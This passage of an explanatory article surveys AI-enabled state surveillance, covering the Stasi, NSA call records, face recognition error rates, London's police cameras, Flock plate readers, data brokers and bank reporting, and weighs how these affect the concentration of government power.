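# AI-enabled state surveillance and the concentration of government power

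## What state surveillance is and what AI changes

State surveillance is a government's systematic gathering and use of information about people. Lyon (2022), in *Surveillance*, defines surveillance in general as "focused, systematic and routine attention to personal details", with the aim of influencing, managing, protecting or directing people. The word comes from the French for watching over, and it covers protective work such as tracing an epidemic or looking for a bomber as well as keeping lists of dissidents. European states have collected data on their citizens since at least the 1500s.

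Artificial intelligence (AI) now automates some surveillance work, such as recognising faces and number plates in camera footage and matching records across databases. Large language models, which are AI systems trained on text, can summarise, translate and classify what people write and say. Supporters expect these tools to solve crimes and stop attacks that would otherwise succeed. Critics fear that a government will use them to find its opponents before any real opposition can form, and that its rulers will become very hard to remove.

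### Targeted and bulk collection, content and metadata

Targeted collection starts with a suspect, while bulk collection gathers data about a whole population or channel, such as every call through a telephone company, before anyone decides which people are of interest.

The line between bulk and targeted collection is hard to draw. A US presidential directive of 2014 treated collection as bulk if the agency used no "discriminant", meaning a search term such as a phone number. In the National Research Council's *Bulk Collection of Signals Intelligence* (2015), an expert committee pointed out two odd results of this definition. An agency that used a term as broad as "Syria" would be doing targeted collection, however many people's data it collected, while an agency that recorded one person's line without any search term would be doing bulk collection. The committee preferred to call collection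 bulk if a significant portion of the data concerns people who are not current targets. It admitted that "significant" is also vague, and described a continuum with no sharp boundary.

Whether the authorities can access data later matters more than who stores it. Anderson, then the UK's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, wrote in a 2016 passage reprinted in *Surveillance by intelligence services* that a power can be a bulk power whether the government or a private company holds the data.

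The other basic distinction is between content, which is what people said, and metadata, which is data about the communication, such as who took part, when, where and for how long. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Spying*, gives the example of a private detective, who can bug a house to record conversations or follow the owner to list their places, purchases and meetings. For a phone call, the metadata is the two numbers, the time and the duration. Metadata can still reveal a lot. A long call to a sister followed by one to a divorce lawyer suggests marital trouble, even without a transcript.

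### From data to action in five steps

The police might *collect* an image of a car as it passes a roadside camera. They *identify* the car from its plate and the owner from the registration. They *join* the sighting to other records, perhaps the owner's earlier journeys or phone contacts. A person or program then *judges* whether the pattern deserves attention. Finally, officials *act* by stopping the car, opening an investigation, refusing a permit or making an arrest.

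The National Research Council's committee described signals intelligence (the interception of communications) in a similar way, as a process of taking in signals, filtering, storing and searching them, and sending reports to other analysts and policymakers. Its model stops before officials act on those reports. Those actions are what harm the person being watched, and whether a court or legislature can stop them matters a good deal for political power.

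### The old limit was human attention

Schneier argues that the need for human labour has always limited mass spying, because somebody had to listen to the conversations and make sense of them. East Germany is the best-documented case of a state that recruited enough people to spy on a mass scale. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) reports that its Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, had around 85,000 regular employees and 142,000 unofficial informers in the 1980s. Together they made up roughly one resident in 75.

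Informers kept their ordinary jobs, gathered information on friends, neighbours and colleagues, and met a Stasi officer regularly to pass it on. Coverage varied widely. Informers who actively spied, rather than only helping with logistics, made up from 0.12 to 1.03 percent of residents, depending on the county. District offices chose their own methods, and historians suspect that some chiefs were more zealous than others. The Stasi preferred quiet methods to open violence. It kept suspects out of university, made them lose promotions or jobs, and spread partly true stories to ruin their reputations.

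Stasi surveillance did lasting damage in East Germany. Lichter and colleagues compared counties on either side of district borders, where the density of informers changed sharply although the central government otherwise held political power. More informers led to less trust in strangers, less political engagement and lower incomes after reunification. A one-standard-deviation increase in informer density, more than a third of the average, cut monthly income by 84 euros.

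Yet the regime fell. Dissent resurfaced in the late 1970s and grew through the 1980s, until the Berlin Wall came down in November 1989, so a very dense network of watchers can coexist with a growing opposition. This doesn't prove that the spying was useless, because it was a single collapse with many causes, and the state did last forty years.

The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, had a different problem, because its machines collected data faster than people could review it. In June 2013 *The Guardian* began to publish classified documents from Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. One programme they exposed gathered nearly all the call records of certain US telephone companies. The legal basis was Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which Congress passed after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

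Medine (2014) explained the programme to Congress in *Statement of David Medine*. He chaired the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency that reviews US counterterrorism measures. The records contained only metadata. Before a search, one of 22 designated officials had to find a reasonable suspicion that a phone number was linked to terrorism. Analysts could then retrieve that number's contacts, the contacts of those contacts, and one further round, a method called contact chaining. If every number had 100 contacts and none overlapped, three rounds from one number would take in about a million numbers. In 2012 the supervising court allowed the database to run these searches automatically.

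Some NSA analysts doubted that more data helped. The Intercept (2015) published about a dozen of the Snowden documents on the subject. In one, from 2012, an analyst compared the NSA to two traders who buy melons for a dollar, sell them for a dollar, and wonder whether they need a bigger truck. A deputy director said in 2011 that a terabyte of data would soon be coming in every second, and "you can't crank that through the existing processes and be effective." The 2013 intelligence budget set aside $48.6 million for "Coping with Information Overload". According to a slideshow from GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, an analyst who gets three leads, one of them interesting, may have time to follow it up, but an analyst who gets three hundred, ten of them interesting, probably can't do much with them. Some of the documents' writers, however, thought the NSA was adjusting well.

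### What the telephone records produced

The oversight board, which had access to classified briefings, could not identify "a single instance" in which the programme made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation into a threat to the United States. In seven years the programme had arguably helped to identify one previously unknown terrorism suspect, who had no part in planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway. Three of the board's five members recommended that the government end the programme.

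The two dissenters, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, thought this was the wrong test. Brand argued that the value of the records might only become clear during another large plot, when analysts had to find connections or rule them out very quickly. Cook stressed that the records helped investigators decide whom to look at first. Both treated the records as insurance against a future plot, so a few years without one can't refute their argument. Findings from a National Research Council committee also offer some technical support. The committee found that bulk collection makes a unique contribution in many cases, and that no software can fully replace it when investigators need to ask about the past of someone they have only just begun to suspect. But the committee studied a wider set of activities than domestic call records, and it left open whether the gain was worth the loss of privacy.

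In 2015 Congress replaced the bulk programme with a narrower one, limited to an approved number's contacts and their contacts. In 2018 the NSA still received more than 434 million records, some of them duplicates, involving 19 million phone numbers, under 14 court orders. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Government's Use of the Call Detail Records Program* (2020) counted 15 intelligence reports that drew on those records over four years. Two gave the FBI information it did not have from other sources, and one of those two led it to open an investigation. The NSA suspended the programme in early 2019, citing its limited intelligence value, its costs and problems with the data.

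Ball (2026), in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, attributes the NSA's poor results to collecting data faster than it could analyze it, and expects AI to close the gap. The board instead found that the call records largely duplicated what the FBI could learn by other means, a problem that faster analysis would not fix. But a failure to find terrorists is weak evidence about how useful the records would be for political purposes. Members of a protest movement are far more numerous than terrorists and mostly call one another openly, so the same records could map them fairly well.

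### What AI adds at each step

Much of what people fear from AI surveillance doesn't need AI. Schneier lists searches that already require only a database of stored metadata. One would find every red sedan that used a certain road last month. Another would find all pairs of phones that moved towards each other, switched off, and came back on an hour later moving apart, which suggests a secret meeting.

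| Step | Possible without modern AI | What AI adds |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | Filming streets, tapping lines, logging calls | A reason to keep recordings that nobody had time to review |
| Identify | Checking papers, plates and phone numbers | Recognising faces across many cameras |
| Join | Linking records that share a number; chaining contacts | Matching inconsistent records and summarising them together |
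| Judge | Keyword searches; people reading a small sample | Sorting speech and text by meaning, in bulk |
| Act | Automatic speeding fines; sending officers | Instant alerts and automatic penalties for many more offences |

The largest change is that software can now judge what people's communications mean. Keyword filters are coarse and easy to evade. A language model can pick out who has discussed a topic, who plans to attend a protest, or who passes instructions on to whom, even in conversations from years ago if somebody kept them. Schneier and Jon Penney make the same point in *AI Surveillance and Social Progress*, a July 2026 essay, writing that software now does work that used to require human analysts. Ball goes further, arguing that every component of the surveillance apparatus exists and is in wide use, so putting it together is now a matter of policy and budget. His opening scenario,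 in which federal agents use AI personas to infiltrate protest groups, is hypothetical, but he seems to be right about the technology.

AI has done less to change the step from judging to acting. A program can issue a fine, but it can't search a flat or question a suspect, and each alarm that officials take seriously still takes up somebody's time. An NSA columnist in the Snowden documents, who had heard earlier promises that technology would bring relief, wrote that more computing power had often increased the demands on human attention. If AI turns GCHQ's three hundred leads into three thousand, it will add to those demands unless it also ranks the leads well.

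### Capable states and concentrated power

Better surveillance gives a state more power over its citizens, a point Medine made about the call records. *Power concentration*, by contrast, means that political power shifts to fewer people, who face fewer checks. *Entrenchment* means that a ruler or ruling group becomes harder to remove through elections, courts, protest or the defection of its own officials.

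A police force may have excellent cameras and still need a judge's warrant, answer to an elected legislature and lose in court. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) similarly treats the executive's monopoly on force and the weakening of oversight as separate characteristics of authoritarian practice. It compares six AI systems, including number-plate cameras in the United States and a policing platform in China, and finds features that enable authoritarian practices in both democracies and autocracies. Central control of the data was not essential. Systems run by security institutions often escaped formal oversight, but systems split among many agencies and companies also escaped it, because responsibility was so spread out that it was hard to hold anyone to account.

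The NSA's phone records programme can be read as evidence that democratic oversight restrains surveillance or that it fails to. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board found no sign that officials had abused this enormous capability, and Congress eventually took it away. But the programme had run in secret since 2001, the court that approved it from 2006 heard only the government's side, and the public debate began with a leak.

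### The argument as a chain

The argument that AI surveillance threatens self-government is that AI makes surveillance cheap, that cheap surveillance reaches most people, that surveillance on that scale prevents opposition, and that rulers who face no opposition escape the checks on them. Each claim depends on the one before, so all four are less likely to hold than any one alone. Someone who gave each claim an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, would put the chance of all four at about 41 percent.

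Surveillance may remain expensive if software produces many false alarms that officials must check. It may fail to reach most people because legislators forbid it, as Congress did in 2015, or because people encrypt their messages and change phones, which the NSA was already complaining about in 2011. It may reach nearly everyone and still not prevent opposition, as in East Germany. Even rulers without organised opponents depend on soldiers, judges and officials who can refuse them, at least until machines replace those people. Theories of permanent rule rely heavily on that possibility.

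A government that wants to escape the checks on its power may not need to watch most people. Watching a few thousand organisers, journalists, judges and wavering officials might be enough, and the Stasi could have watched that many with paper files.

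## Cameras, number-plate readers and face recognition

To watch a few thousand organisers in a city of millions, police have to pick them out from everyone else. A Stasi informer could do this because he already knew his neighbours, but cameras with recognition software can also identify strangers. The software's error rate limits how many people police can usefully look for and determines how many bystanders they stop by mistake.

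### From a face to an alert

Face recognition software first finds the faces in an image, a step called detection. A neural network, a program that learns from examples, then converts each face into a template, which is a list of usually hundreds of numbers. In training, the network learns to produce similar templates from photos of the same person and dissimilar templates from photos of different people.

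The software compares two templates by computing a similarity score. One common score is the cosine of the angle between the templates, treated as vectors, so identical templates score 1 and unrelated ones score near 0. To search a crowd, the software compares each passing face with a gallery of stored templates. In live policing, the gallery is a watchlist of people the system has to look for. If a score reaches a preset threshold, the system sends an alert, and an officer compares the two faces and decides whether to approach the person.

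The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition software from developers around the world. According to NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), a similarity score is not the probability that two photos show the same person. Each developer uses its own scale, and a threshold that suits one version of an algorithm may not suit the next.

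Face recognition is easier at a passport gate than on a street camera because the gate only checks a claimed identity, by comparing the traveller's face with the passport photo (one-to-one matching, or 1:1). A street camera system has to search the whole watchlist (one-to-many, or 1:N), and any entry could produce a false match. Detectives with a photo from a crime scene often search without a similarity threshold. The software ranks the most similar faces, and the detectives judge the candidates. Such a search always returns somebody, even if the culprit isn't in the database.

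The software can make a false match, by wrongly matching two people, or a miss, by failing to recognise someone who is in the gallery. Raising the threshold reduces false matches and increases misses. A better algorithm can reduce both, but the operator of a given algorithm can only reduce one by increasing the other. Police might accept hundreds of false alerts to avoid missing a bomber, but they probably shouldn't accept that many to avoid missing a shoplifter.

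### Why large databases produce more false matches

NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* gives a simple model of how errors grow with the size of the gallery. Let *f* be the false match rate, meaning the chance that one comparison between two different people reaches the threshold, and let *N* be the number of people in the gallery. A passer-by who isn't in the gallery avoids a false match only if all *N* comparisons stay below the threshold. If the comparisons are independent and each has the same *f*, the chance of that is (1 − *f*)^*N*, so:

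chance of at least one false match = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*

With a false match rate of one in a million, the results are:

| People in the gallery | Chance that a passer-by who isn't in it matches someone | False alerts per 100,000 such passers-by |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 995 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 9,516 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 63,212 |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995% | 99,995 |

While the chance is small, it is roughly *N* times *f*, so a watchlist twice as long produces twice as many false alerts.

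The independence assumption isn't quite true. The same face enters all *N* comparisons, and some people look like a lot of other people. If false matches cluster on those people, fewer passers-by will have a false match than the formula predicts, but some will have several. The make-up of the gallery also matters, because software confuses people of the same sex, age and ancestry more often than people chosen at random. NIST describes a significant minority of algorithms that don't search by making *N* separate comparisons, so the formula doesn't apply to them and their errors have to be measured directly. Some of these algorithms hold the false-alarm rate constant however large the gallery grows.

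### What the latest tests found

The best face recognition algorithms are now very accurate on clean photos. *NIST FRTE 1:1 face verification results reveal wide accuracy gaps across applications*, a trade-press article in Biometric Update on NIST's October and November 2026 results, reports that four algorithms tied for first place on police mugshots. When two photos showed the same person, these algorithms failed to match them 0.20 percent of the time, at a threshold that allowed one false match in 100,000 comparisons. Algorithms from twelve more developers failed 0.21 percent of the time.

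Searching is harder, but the best algorithms do it well. According to Biometric Update's *Idemia PS face biometrics score high accuracy at scale*, one algorithm from the French company Idemia searched a gallery of 12 million people and missed 1.11 percent of those it should have found, with a false alarm in 0.1 percent of searches for people who weren't there. If the independence model holds for this algorithm, that is about one false match in 12 billion comparisons. The one-in-a-million rate in the table is therefore far higher than good software can achieve on good photos.

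The algorithms are much less accurate with poor images. The same Idemia algorithm missed 0.05 percent of people in mugshots, 0.55 percent in webcam pictures, 4.74 percent in pictures from self-service kiosks and 7.50 percent in side views. (The 0.05 percent presumably comes from a looser setting than the 1.11 percent, since Biometric Update gives both for the 12-million gallery.) One-to-one matching shows a similar loss. Biometric Update's *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (2026) reports that in the September 2026 results the best algorithms missed 0.06 percent of pairs of visa photos, but most of the leaders missed 3.7 to 4 percent when one photo came from a kiosk. One newcomer missed only 0.53 percent, so the kiosk problem may be solvable. Recognising people in a crowd is probably harder, because they may be looking at their phones or wearing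 hats, whereas people at a kiosk are trying to be recognised.

Error rates also differ between groups. In the September results, West Africans had the largest disparity of any regional group for 97.3 percent of algorithms. Women fared worse than men for 98.8 percent of them, and people over 65 fared worst among the age groups for 98.2 percent.

The gap varies widely between algorithms. In one NIST example, East Asian women set off false alarms about 200 times as often as European women. In another, West African women did so about 19 times as often, and in a third, no group had more than three times the European women's rate. Part of the 200-fold gap comes from the test gallery, which held more than three times as many East Asian women as East European women and so offered more chances for a false match. But the gallery held fewer than half as many West African women as East European women,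 so the 19-fold figure probably understates how much more easily that software confuses West African women.

False matches and misses have different causes. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* attributes false matches mainly to faces that are alike, and says they occur even in perfect photos. An algorithm trained on too few faces from some group may also be worse at telling people in that group apart. Misses depend more on the photography. Dim light hides the features of dark-skinned people, strong light washes out fair-skinned people, and a camera at a fixed height catches very tall or short people at a bad angle. Better cameras would therefore reduce misses but would do little about false matches.

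### Live face recognition in London

London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) has used live face recognition operationally since 2020, mostly from vans. As of November 2026, its latest annual report covered September 2024 to September 2025, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*. Over that year the cameras scanned more than three million faces, and the Met's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) credits them with 962 arrests. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reported ten false alerts, none of which led to an arrest.

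| Operation | Faces scanned | False alerts | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met, September 2024 to September 2025 | over 3 million | 10 | 962 |
| Met, fixed cameras in Croydon, October 2025 to March 2026 | over 470,000 | 1 | 173 |
| British Transport Police, London rail stations, February to July 2026 | over 500,000 | 1 | 0 |

Published totals vary, probably because they cover different twelve-month periods. South East Londoner's *Live facial recognition* reports 3.5 million faces and 1,010 arrests in calendar year 2025, while police have also cited 4.2 million faces and more than 1,100 arrests for "last year". All of these totals amount to roughly one arrest for every three or four thousand faces.

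The Met puts its false-alert rate at 0.0003 percent of faces scanned. Almost any system would look good by that measure, because very few of the people scanned are on the watchlist. Precision, the share of flagged people who are on the watchlist, is more informative, and the Met does well on this too. If each of the 962 arrests followed a correct alert, at most about 1 percent of alerts were false.

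These results are much better than the laboratory figures suggest. A false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, as in Idemia's search of 12 million entries, would have produced about 3,000 false alerts among three million passers-by. The Met's watchlists are far shorter, and it can set a strict threshold. A strict threshold also causes more misses, and nobody knows how many wanted people walked past the cameras, because a miss leaves no record.

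The police argue that the system finds dangerous people officers would otherwise miss. Over a quarter of the 962 arrests involved violence against women and girls, including suspected rape and strangulation. Of the roughly 1,400 people arrested this way up to September 2025, more than 1,000 had been charged or cautioned. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, the system produced 214 alerts and contributed to 121 of 636 arrests, up from 61 the year before, according to the news site Arab48's *تقنية التعرف إلى الوجوه توسّع حضورها في شوارع لندن* (2026). Officers at the carnival also used the system to check whether 86 registered sex offenders were keeping to their conditions, and arrested seven, so an alert without an arrest isn't necessarily an error. The government also says that crime around Croydon fell while the fixed cameras were there, though a fall in one place over six months could have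 other causes.

Critics doubt that this justifies scanning millions of people who aren't suspected of anything. Their best example is the British Transport Police trial. Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* reports that it cost more than £320,000, took nearly 100 hours of police time and produced a single alert, which was false. After the first 330,000 faces had been scanned, the campaign group Big Brother Watch said in *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) that the figures "would be laughable" if they weren't so troubling. Fraser Sampson, a former UK surveillance camera commissioner, questioned whether the trial was proportionate. The trial's false-alert rate, one in half a million, was slightly lower than the Met's, but it found nobody on the watchlist, either because hardly any of them used those stations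 on those days or because the cameras missed them.

Eight of the Met's ten false alerts involved black people. The force called the sample very small and the imbalance statistically insignificant. Whether chance can explain the imbalance depends on what share of passers-by were black. If half were, eight or more of the ten would be black by chance about 5 percent of the time, and if 30 percent were, about 0.2 percent of the time. The algorithm may not be at fault, because a watchlist with many black people on it would also produce more false matches among black passers-by.

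Police forces now compile a watchlist for each deployment and usually discard it afterwards. Ben Russell, who leads on face recognition for British police, told LBC in *Top Met cop says national facial recognition 'watchlist' would be vital* that he wants a national watchlist of serious offenders. When a Manchester team plays football in London, for example, he says police would want to look for people wanted in Manchester too. He also says that adding everyone wanted anywhere in Britain would be disproportionate. The simple model supports this view, since a list ten times as long would have given the Met about 100 false alerts instead of ten, unless it raised the threshold and missed more people on the list.

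Chris Jones of the civil liberties group Statewatch opposes the technology entirely and compares it to what the Chinese government does. The Met's low error rate doesn't answer this objection, because a government that put protest organisers on the watchlist would find them just as accurately. The British system does limit political use by deleting the faces of people who aren't on the watchlist, so live recognition doesn't build a record of where everyone has been. Ordinary security footage is kept for longer, 31 days in the case of the British Transport Police, and investigators could run a face search on it afterwards.

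### Voices and ways of walking

Voice recognition works like face recognition. Software converts a recording into a template and compares it with stored templates, which lets an agency look for a known speaker across many intercepted calls. Noise, short clips and poor phone lines make matching less accurate, and AI can now imitate a voice well enough to cause false matches and misses.

Gait recognition identifies people by their body shape and movement, usually from a sequence of silhouettes or the positions of their joints. It can work at a distance, from behind, or on someone in a mask. But a heavy coat, a bag, different shoes or a new camera angle can change how a person's gait appears, so it works better for narrowing down a group than for picking one person out of a city.

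### Number plates and Flock's network

A number-plate reader photographs every passing vehicle and turns the plate into text. Reading a plate is easier than recognising a face, because governments design plates to be legible and give each vehicle a different one. The UK developed the technology in the mid-1970s for terrorism investigations. Plate readers can send an alert when a car on a watchlist passes, and a network of them can reconstruct a car's movements over days or weeks. They identify vehicles, so police still have to establish who was driving.

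Even when a number-plate reader reads a plate correctly, an error in the list it checks against can lead to a mistaken stop. Tom's Hardware's *Flock seeks to have security researchers' map of Flock cameras taken down* (2026) mentions a car reviewer whom officers surrounded in a shop's car park and held for an hour because somebody had mistyped a police report.

The largest US supplier is Flock Safety, founded in 2017, which sells to police forces, businesses and homeowners' associations. Besides the plate, its software records what it calls a vehicle signature, including make, colour, dents, bumper stickers and roof racks. Police can then search in ordinary language, such as for a "red pickup truck with a dog in the bed", an example from SlashGear's *How Many Flock Cameras Are In The US?* (2026). This helps when a witness didn't see the plate or a thief has changed it. A description fits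 many vehicles, so the search produces candidates for someone to check. Flock says that its plate readers don't recognise faces, but BGR's *Flock Cameras Are Tracking More Than License Plates* notes that the company advertises searches of footage for people by their clothing, such as a "man in blue shirt and cowboy hat".

Published counts of Flock's cameras range from about 120,000 to over 335,000. The higher number comes from Joshua Michael, a security researcher who found an unprotected access token on Flock's servers and downloaded its device records in December 2025. Several news outlets reported all 335,701 records as cameras. In *Flock's Camera Count Was Roughly Right* (2026), DeFlock The USA examined the file and found that 83,427 of the devices were only planned and 38,190 were out of service. The 214,073 in service included microphones that detect sounds such as gunshots, processing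 units and other kinds of camera. Only 123,638 were working plate readers, which fits the company's claim of more than 120,000. DeFlock The USA campaigns against Flock, so it had no reason to make the network look smaller.

The same file explains why Pew Research Center's *What We Know* (2026) reports that Michael's map shows as many as 175,000 Flock cameras. Jalopnik's *Flock Forces Website Showing Camera Locations To Shut Down, Because 'Transparency Matters'* (2026) found 175,269 plate readers of Flock's main model listed on his site. That total must include planned and retired cameras, since fewer than 119,000 of that model were in service. By September 2026, volunteers had mapped roughly 110,000 cameras that they had seen themselves. About half of those are in five states, and Georgia has the most per capita, at 80 per 100,000 people. Pew Research Center found that the public agencies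 with voluntary transparency pages listed 39,465 cameras, only 36 percent of the number that volunteers had mapped.

Police can use cameras in distant towns. De Boer (2026) reports in *Only a Third of Flock's Surveillance Cameras Appear in Public Agency Records* that agencies that disclose their sharing give a median of 217 other organisations access, nearly all in law enforcement. A lawsuit in Virginia revealed that, in four months, cameras had logged one driver 526 times (about four times a day) and another 849 times (about seven times a day). Records this frequent are enough to work out where someone lives, works and spends the night.

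Flock estimates that its cameras helped with more than a million police investigations in 2025, but "helped" could mean anything from solving a murder to confirming what a detective already knew. Police access to the camera data also makes abuse easy. Fortune (2026) reported that police in Florida arrested one of their own officers in August 2026. He had run more than 700 unauthorised searches for his estranged wife's car over nearly two years, even though the system logged each one.

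Flock's plate readers are a form of bulk collection because they keep a record of every car they see, whereas London's live face recognition deletes the data of people who aren't on a watchlist. After a demonstration, police could look up which cars had passed through the surrounding streets, and then where else those cars had been. Flock has normally kept the data for 30 days and plans to cut this to seven from January 2027, except for evidence tied to a case number. The shorter period would make it much harder to reconstruct somebody's past movements, but a week is still long enough to find out who drove to a protest.

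## Phone, payment and utility records, and how governments obtain them

A plate reader records a car only when it drives past, but most people carry a phone that can reveal their location all day. Phone companies, banks, tax offices and power companies also keep detailed records about people, mostly to send bills, prevent fraud or run their networks. A government that wants to track someone can usually get the data from these organizations instead of collecting it itself.

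### What the records reveal

| Record | What it usually shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Cell-tower logs | Roughly where a phone was whenever it was on | The exact place (the error can be hundreds of metres in a city and kilometres in the countryside) |
| App location | A phone's position, often to within metres | Times when no app was collecting it |
| Message metadata | Who contacts whom, when and how often | What they wrote |
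| Bank and card records | Employers, shops, donations, subscriptions | Cash, and usually the items bought |
| Tax and benefit files | Income, address, household, disability | Recent changes |
| Electricity use | When people are at home, and some of their appliances | Which resident did what |

Tower logs are less precise than app data but harder to avoid. People can refuse to let an app use their location, but a phone can't receive calls unless the network tracks roughly where it is. Encrypted messaging hides what people write, though the company that delivers the messages can often still see who is writing to whom.

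Bank records include the account holder's verified name, so a monthly payment to a union identifies the member immediately. A location record shows only that a phone was at the union's office, and an analyst still has to work out whose it was. Tax and benefit files also include names, and people can't easily withhold the information in them.

### Four routes to the data

Governments can intercept data, compel a company to hand it over, take it from another agency, or buy it. These methods differ mainly in who has a chance to refuse.

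*Interception* means taking data directly from the channel, for example by tapping a cable or setting up a fake mobile mast that nearby phones connect to. The phone company may never find out. Spies can also abuse the signalling system that mobile operators use to ask one another for a phone's location when routing calls. A researcher at Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates surveillance, has described attempts to exploit weaknesses in mobile networks to track US personnel during the Iran war.

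In *legal compulsion*, a government uses a warrant, a court order or a standing duty to report to make a company hand over records. The company knows about the demand and can sometimes fight it. Section 702, a US law, lets agencies collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants by compelling American companies to help. It lapsed in June 2026, but the NSA can continue under it until March 2027, according to Mother Jones.

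*Sharing* means that the agency that collected the data passes it to another agency, which uses it for a different purpose. This can be useful, as when a benefits office checks a claim against tax records. But people gave the information for the original purpose, usually because they had to. In *AI-Powered Surveillance Is Turning the United States into a Digital Police State* (2026), Epstein, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Massachusetts, writes that federal agencies often benefit when state and local police expand their surveillance.

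*Purchase* means paying a data broker, a company that collects and sells personal data from apps, shops and records. The practice is older than smartphones. Bedoya, then a commissioner of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), recalled a 2001 survey which found that brokers let federal agents "download comprehensive dossiers on almost any adult". The broker has no reason to refuse the sale, and the person whose data is sold doesn't know about it and so can't object.

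One company may supply tools for several ways of obtaining records. Citizen Lab's *Uncovering Webloc* (2026) describes how the US firm Penlink sells software that organises the call records and account data police obtain with warrants from companies such as Verizon and Google. Penlink also sells Webloc, which searches commercially bought phone location data. Police who can't get a warrant for somebody's phone records might still find the phone's location in Webloc, so restricting one way of obtaining data may do little if another remains available.

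### From a weather app to a government agency

A woman at a political meeting might open a free weather app, which she has allowed to use her location for the forecast. As the page loads, the app asks an advertising company to fill a space on the screen. That company puts what it knows about her into a *bid request* and sends it to thousands of possible advertisers, who have a fraction of a second to make an offer. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, the request can contain her GPS coordinates, IP address, device details, inferred interests, the name of the app, and her advertising ID, a code that Apple or Google assigns to each phone.

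This auction is called real-time bidding. Only one advertiser gets to show her an ad, but every participant receives her data, including those that never meant to bid. A data broker can therefore pose as an advertiser and keep the data. It can also pay app developers to include its software development kit, code that sends users' locations directly to the broker.

The record might next reach Gravy Analytics, a Virginia data broker. In its complaint *In the Matter of Gravy Analytics, Inc., and Venntel, Inc.*, the FTC alleged that Gravy bought location data from other suppliers and passed it to its subsidiary Venntel, which sold it to government customers and contractors. The two companies claimed to process over 17 billion signals from about a billion devices every day. That is an average of about 17 per device, too few to follow somebody from street to street but enough to work out where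 they live and work.

An agency with Venntel's tools can draw a line around the meeting hall on a map and get a list of the devices that were inside it. It can then trace the earlier movements of one of those devices. Venntel told customers that, by tracking one phone for 90 days, it had found the user's "bed down location", workplace and visits to government buildings. An analyst who knows where a phone is at night can look up who lives there. Other brokers sell the link between advertising IDs and names, which may make that step unnecessary. Gravy also sold ready-made lists of devices, including one of people it classed as political activists.

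No public document traces a single person's record all the way to a government agency, but agencies have confirmed that they obtain such data. 404 Media's *CBP Tapped Into the Online Advertising Ecosystem To Track Peoples' Movements* revealed an internal document about a 2019–2021 trial by US Customs and Border Protection (CBP). Heise online quotes the document's description of data from real-time bidding (RTB): "RTB-sourced location data is recorded when an advertisement is served." CBP told Senator Ron Wyden in 2023 that it would stop buying location data from brokers, according to Techdirt, but EFF reports that CBP and other federal agencies have continued to buy it.

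Webloc makes such searches routine. According to Citizen Lab's documents, it has records from up to 500 million devices, going back up to three years and updated every four to 24 hours. One screenshot shows data on a man in Abu Dhabi whose phone had 141 apps and had revealed 81 GPS positions over five days. Hungary's domestic intelligence service has used Webloc since at least 2022, and El Salvador's police bought it in 2021.

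The location data is less accurate and less complete than the sales material suggests. Phones often misjudge their position by several metres, especially indoors. The FTC concluded that Gravy's coordinates could show which room someone was in because they had five decimal places, enough to specify a point to within about a metre, but the extra digits don't make the phone's estimate more accurate. Citizen Lab notes that the industry admits much of its location data is inaccurate. Coverage has also shrunk. After Apple made apps ask for permission to use the advertising ID in 2021, 96 percent of US users refused, according to EFF. Brokers responded by concentrating on apps that need a location to work, such as those for weather, fitness and dating. A list of people at a protest compiled from this data would therefore have many gaps, but it could still include hundreds of people.

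Companies in this market say that users consent. The FTC found a consent screen that opened with "Let's get you some cash" and asked for the user's location to show nearby offers, without mentioning brokers or governments. Penlink told Citizen Lab that its providers now obtain consent and filter out sensitive places, and that police use its tools to find kidnapped children and traffickers. A list of the phones near an abduction could well be the best lead police have. The same kind of search can also list the phones at a meeting hall. US agencies run these searches without a warrant, and critics argue that they should need one.

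### Banks and payment platforms

In most countries the law requires banks to look for suspicious transactions and report them to the authorities, without waiting for a request and without telling the customer. Their software applies fixed rules, such as flagging repeated cash deposits just below a reporting limit. Many banks also use models that learn each customer's normal behaviour and score departures from it. A student's account that suddenly forwards thousands of dollars a day to strangers would get a high score, because criminals recruit students to move money. An employee then reviews the alert and decides whether to file a suspicious-activity report.

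In the 2023 fiscal year, US financial institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports, and another 20.8 million reports on cash transactions above $10,000. Banks file suspicious activity reports when in doubt because they risk a large fine if they miss a money launderer and almost nothing if they report an innocent customer. Investigators like the resulting database because it lets them look up people who only became suspects years later. Banks don't tell customers about suspicious activity reports, so customers can't correct them.

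The government also decides what counts as a financial crime. Russia banned the opposition leader Alexei Navalny's Anti-Corruption Foundation as extremist in 2021, and has since used payment records to prosecute people who sent it small donations. These prosecutions didn't require sophisticated AI, because banks already had each donor's name, the date and the recipient.

Payment apps can hold even more detail, especially where a few companies dominate. WeChat Pay has about 47 percent of the Chinese market and Alipay about 32 percent, according to The Paypers' *China introduces interest on digital BNY to boost adoption*. Since 2018 China has routed online payments from these apps through a central clearing house, so the state could see the flow of money well before its digital currency became widely available.

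### China's digital yuan

The e-CNY, or digital yuan, is electronic money that the People's Bank of China (PBOC), the central bank, has tested with the public since about 2020. People hold it in a wallet, usually an app, and the more identification they provide, the more they can spend. Forkast reported the original limits for two of the four wallet types:

| Identification | Single payment | Payments per day | Balance |
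|---|---|---|---|
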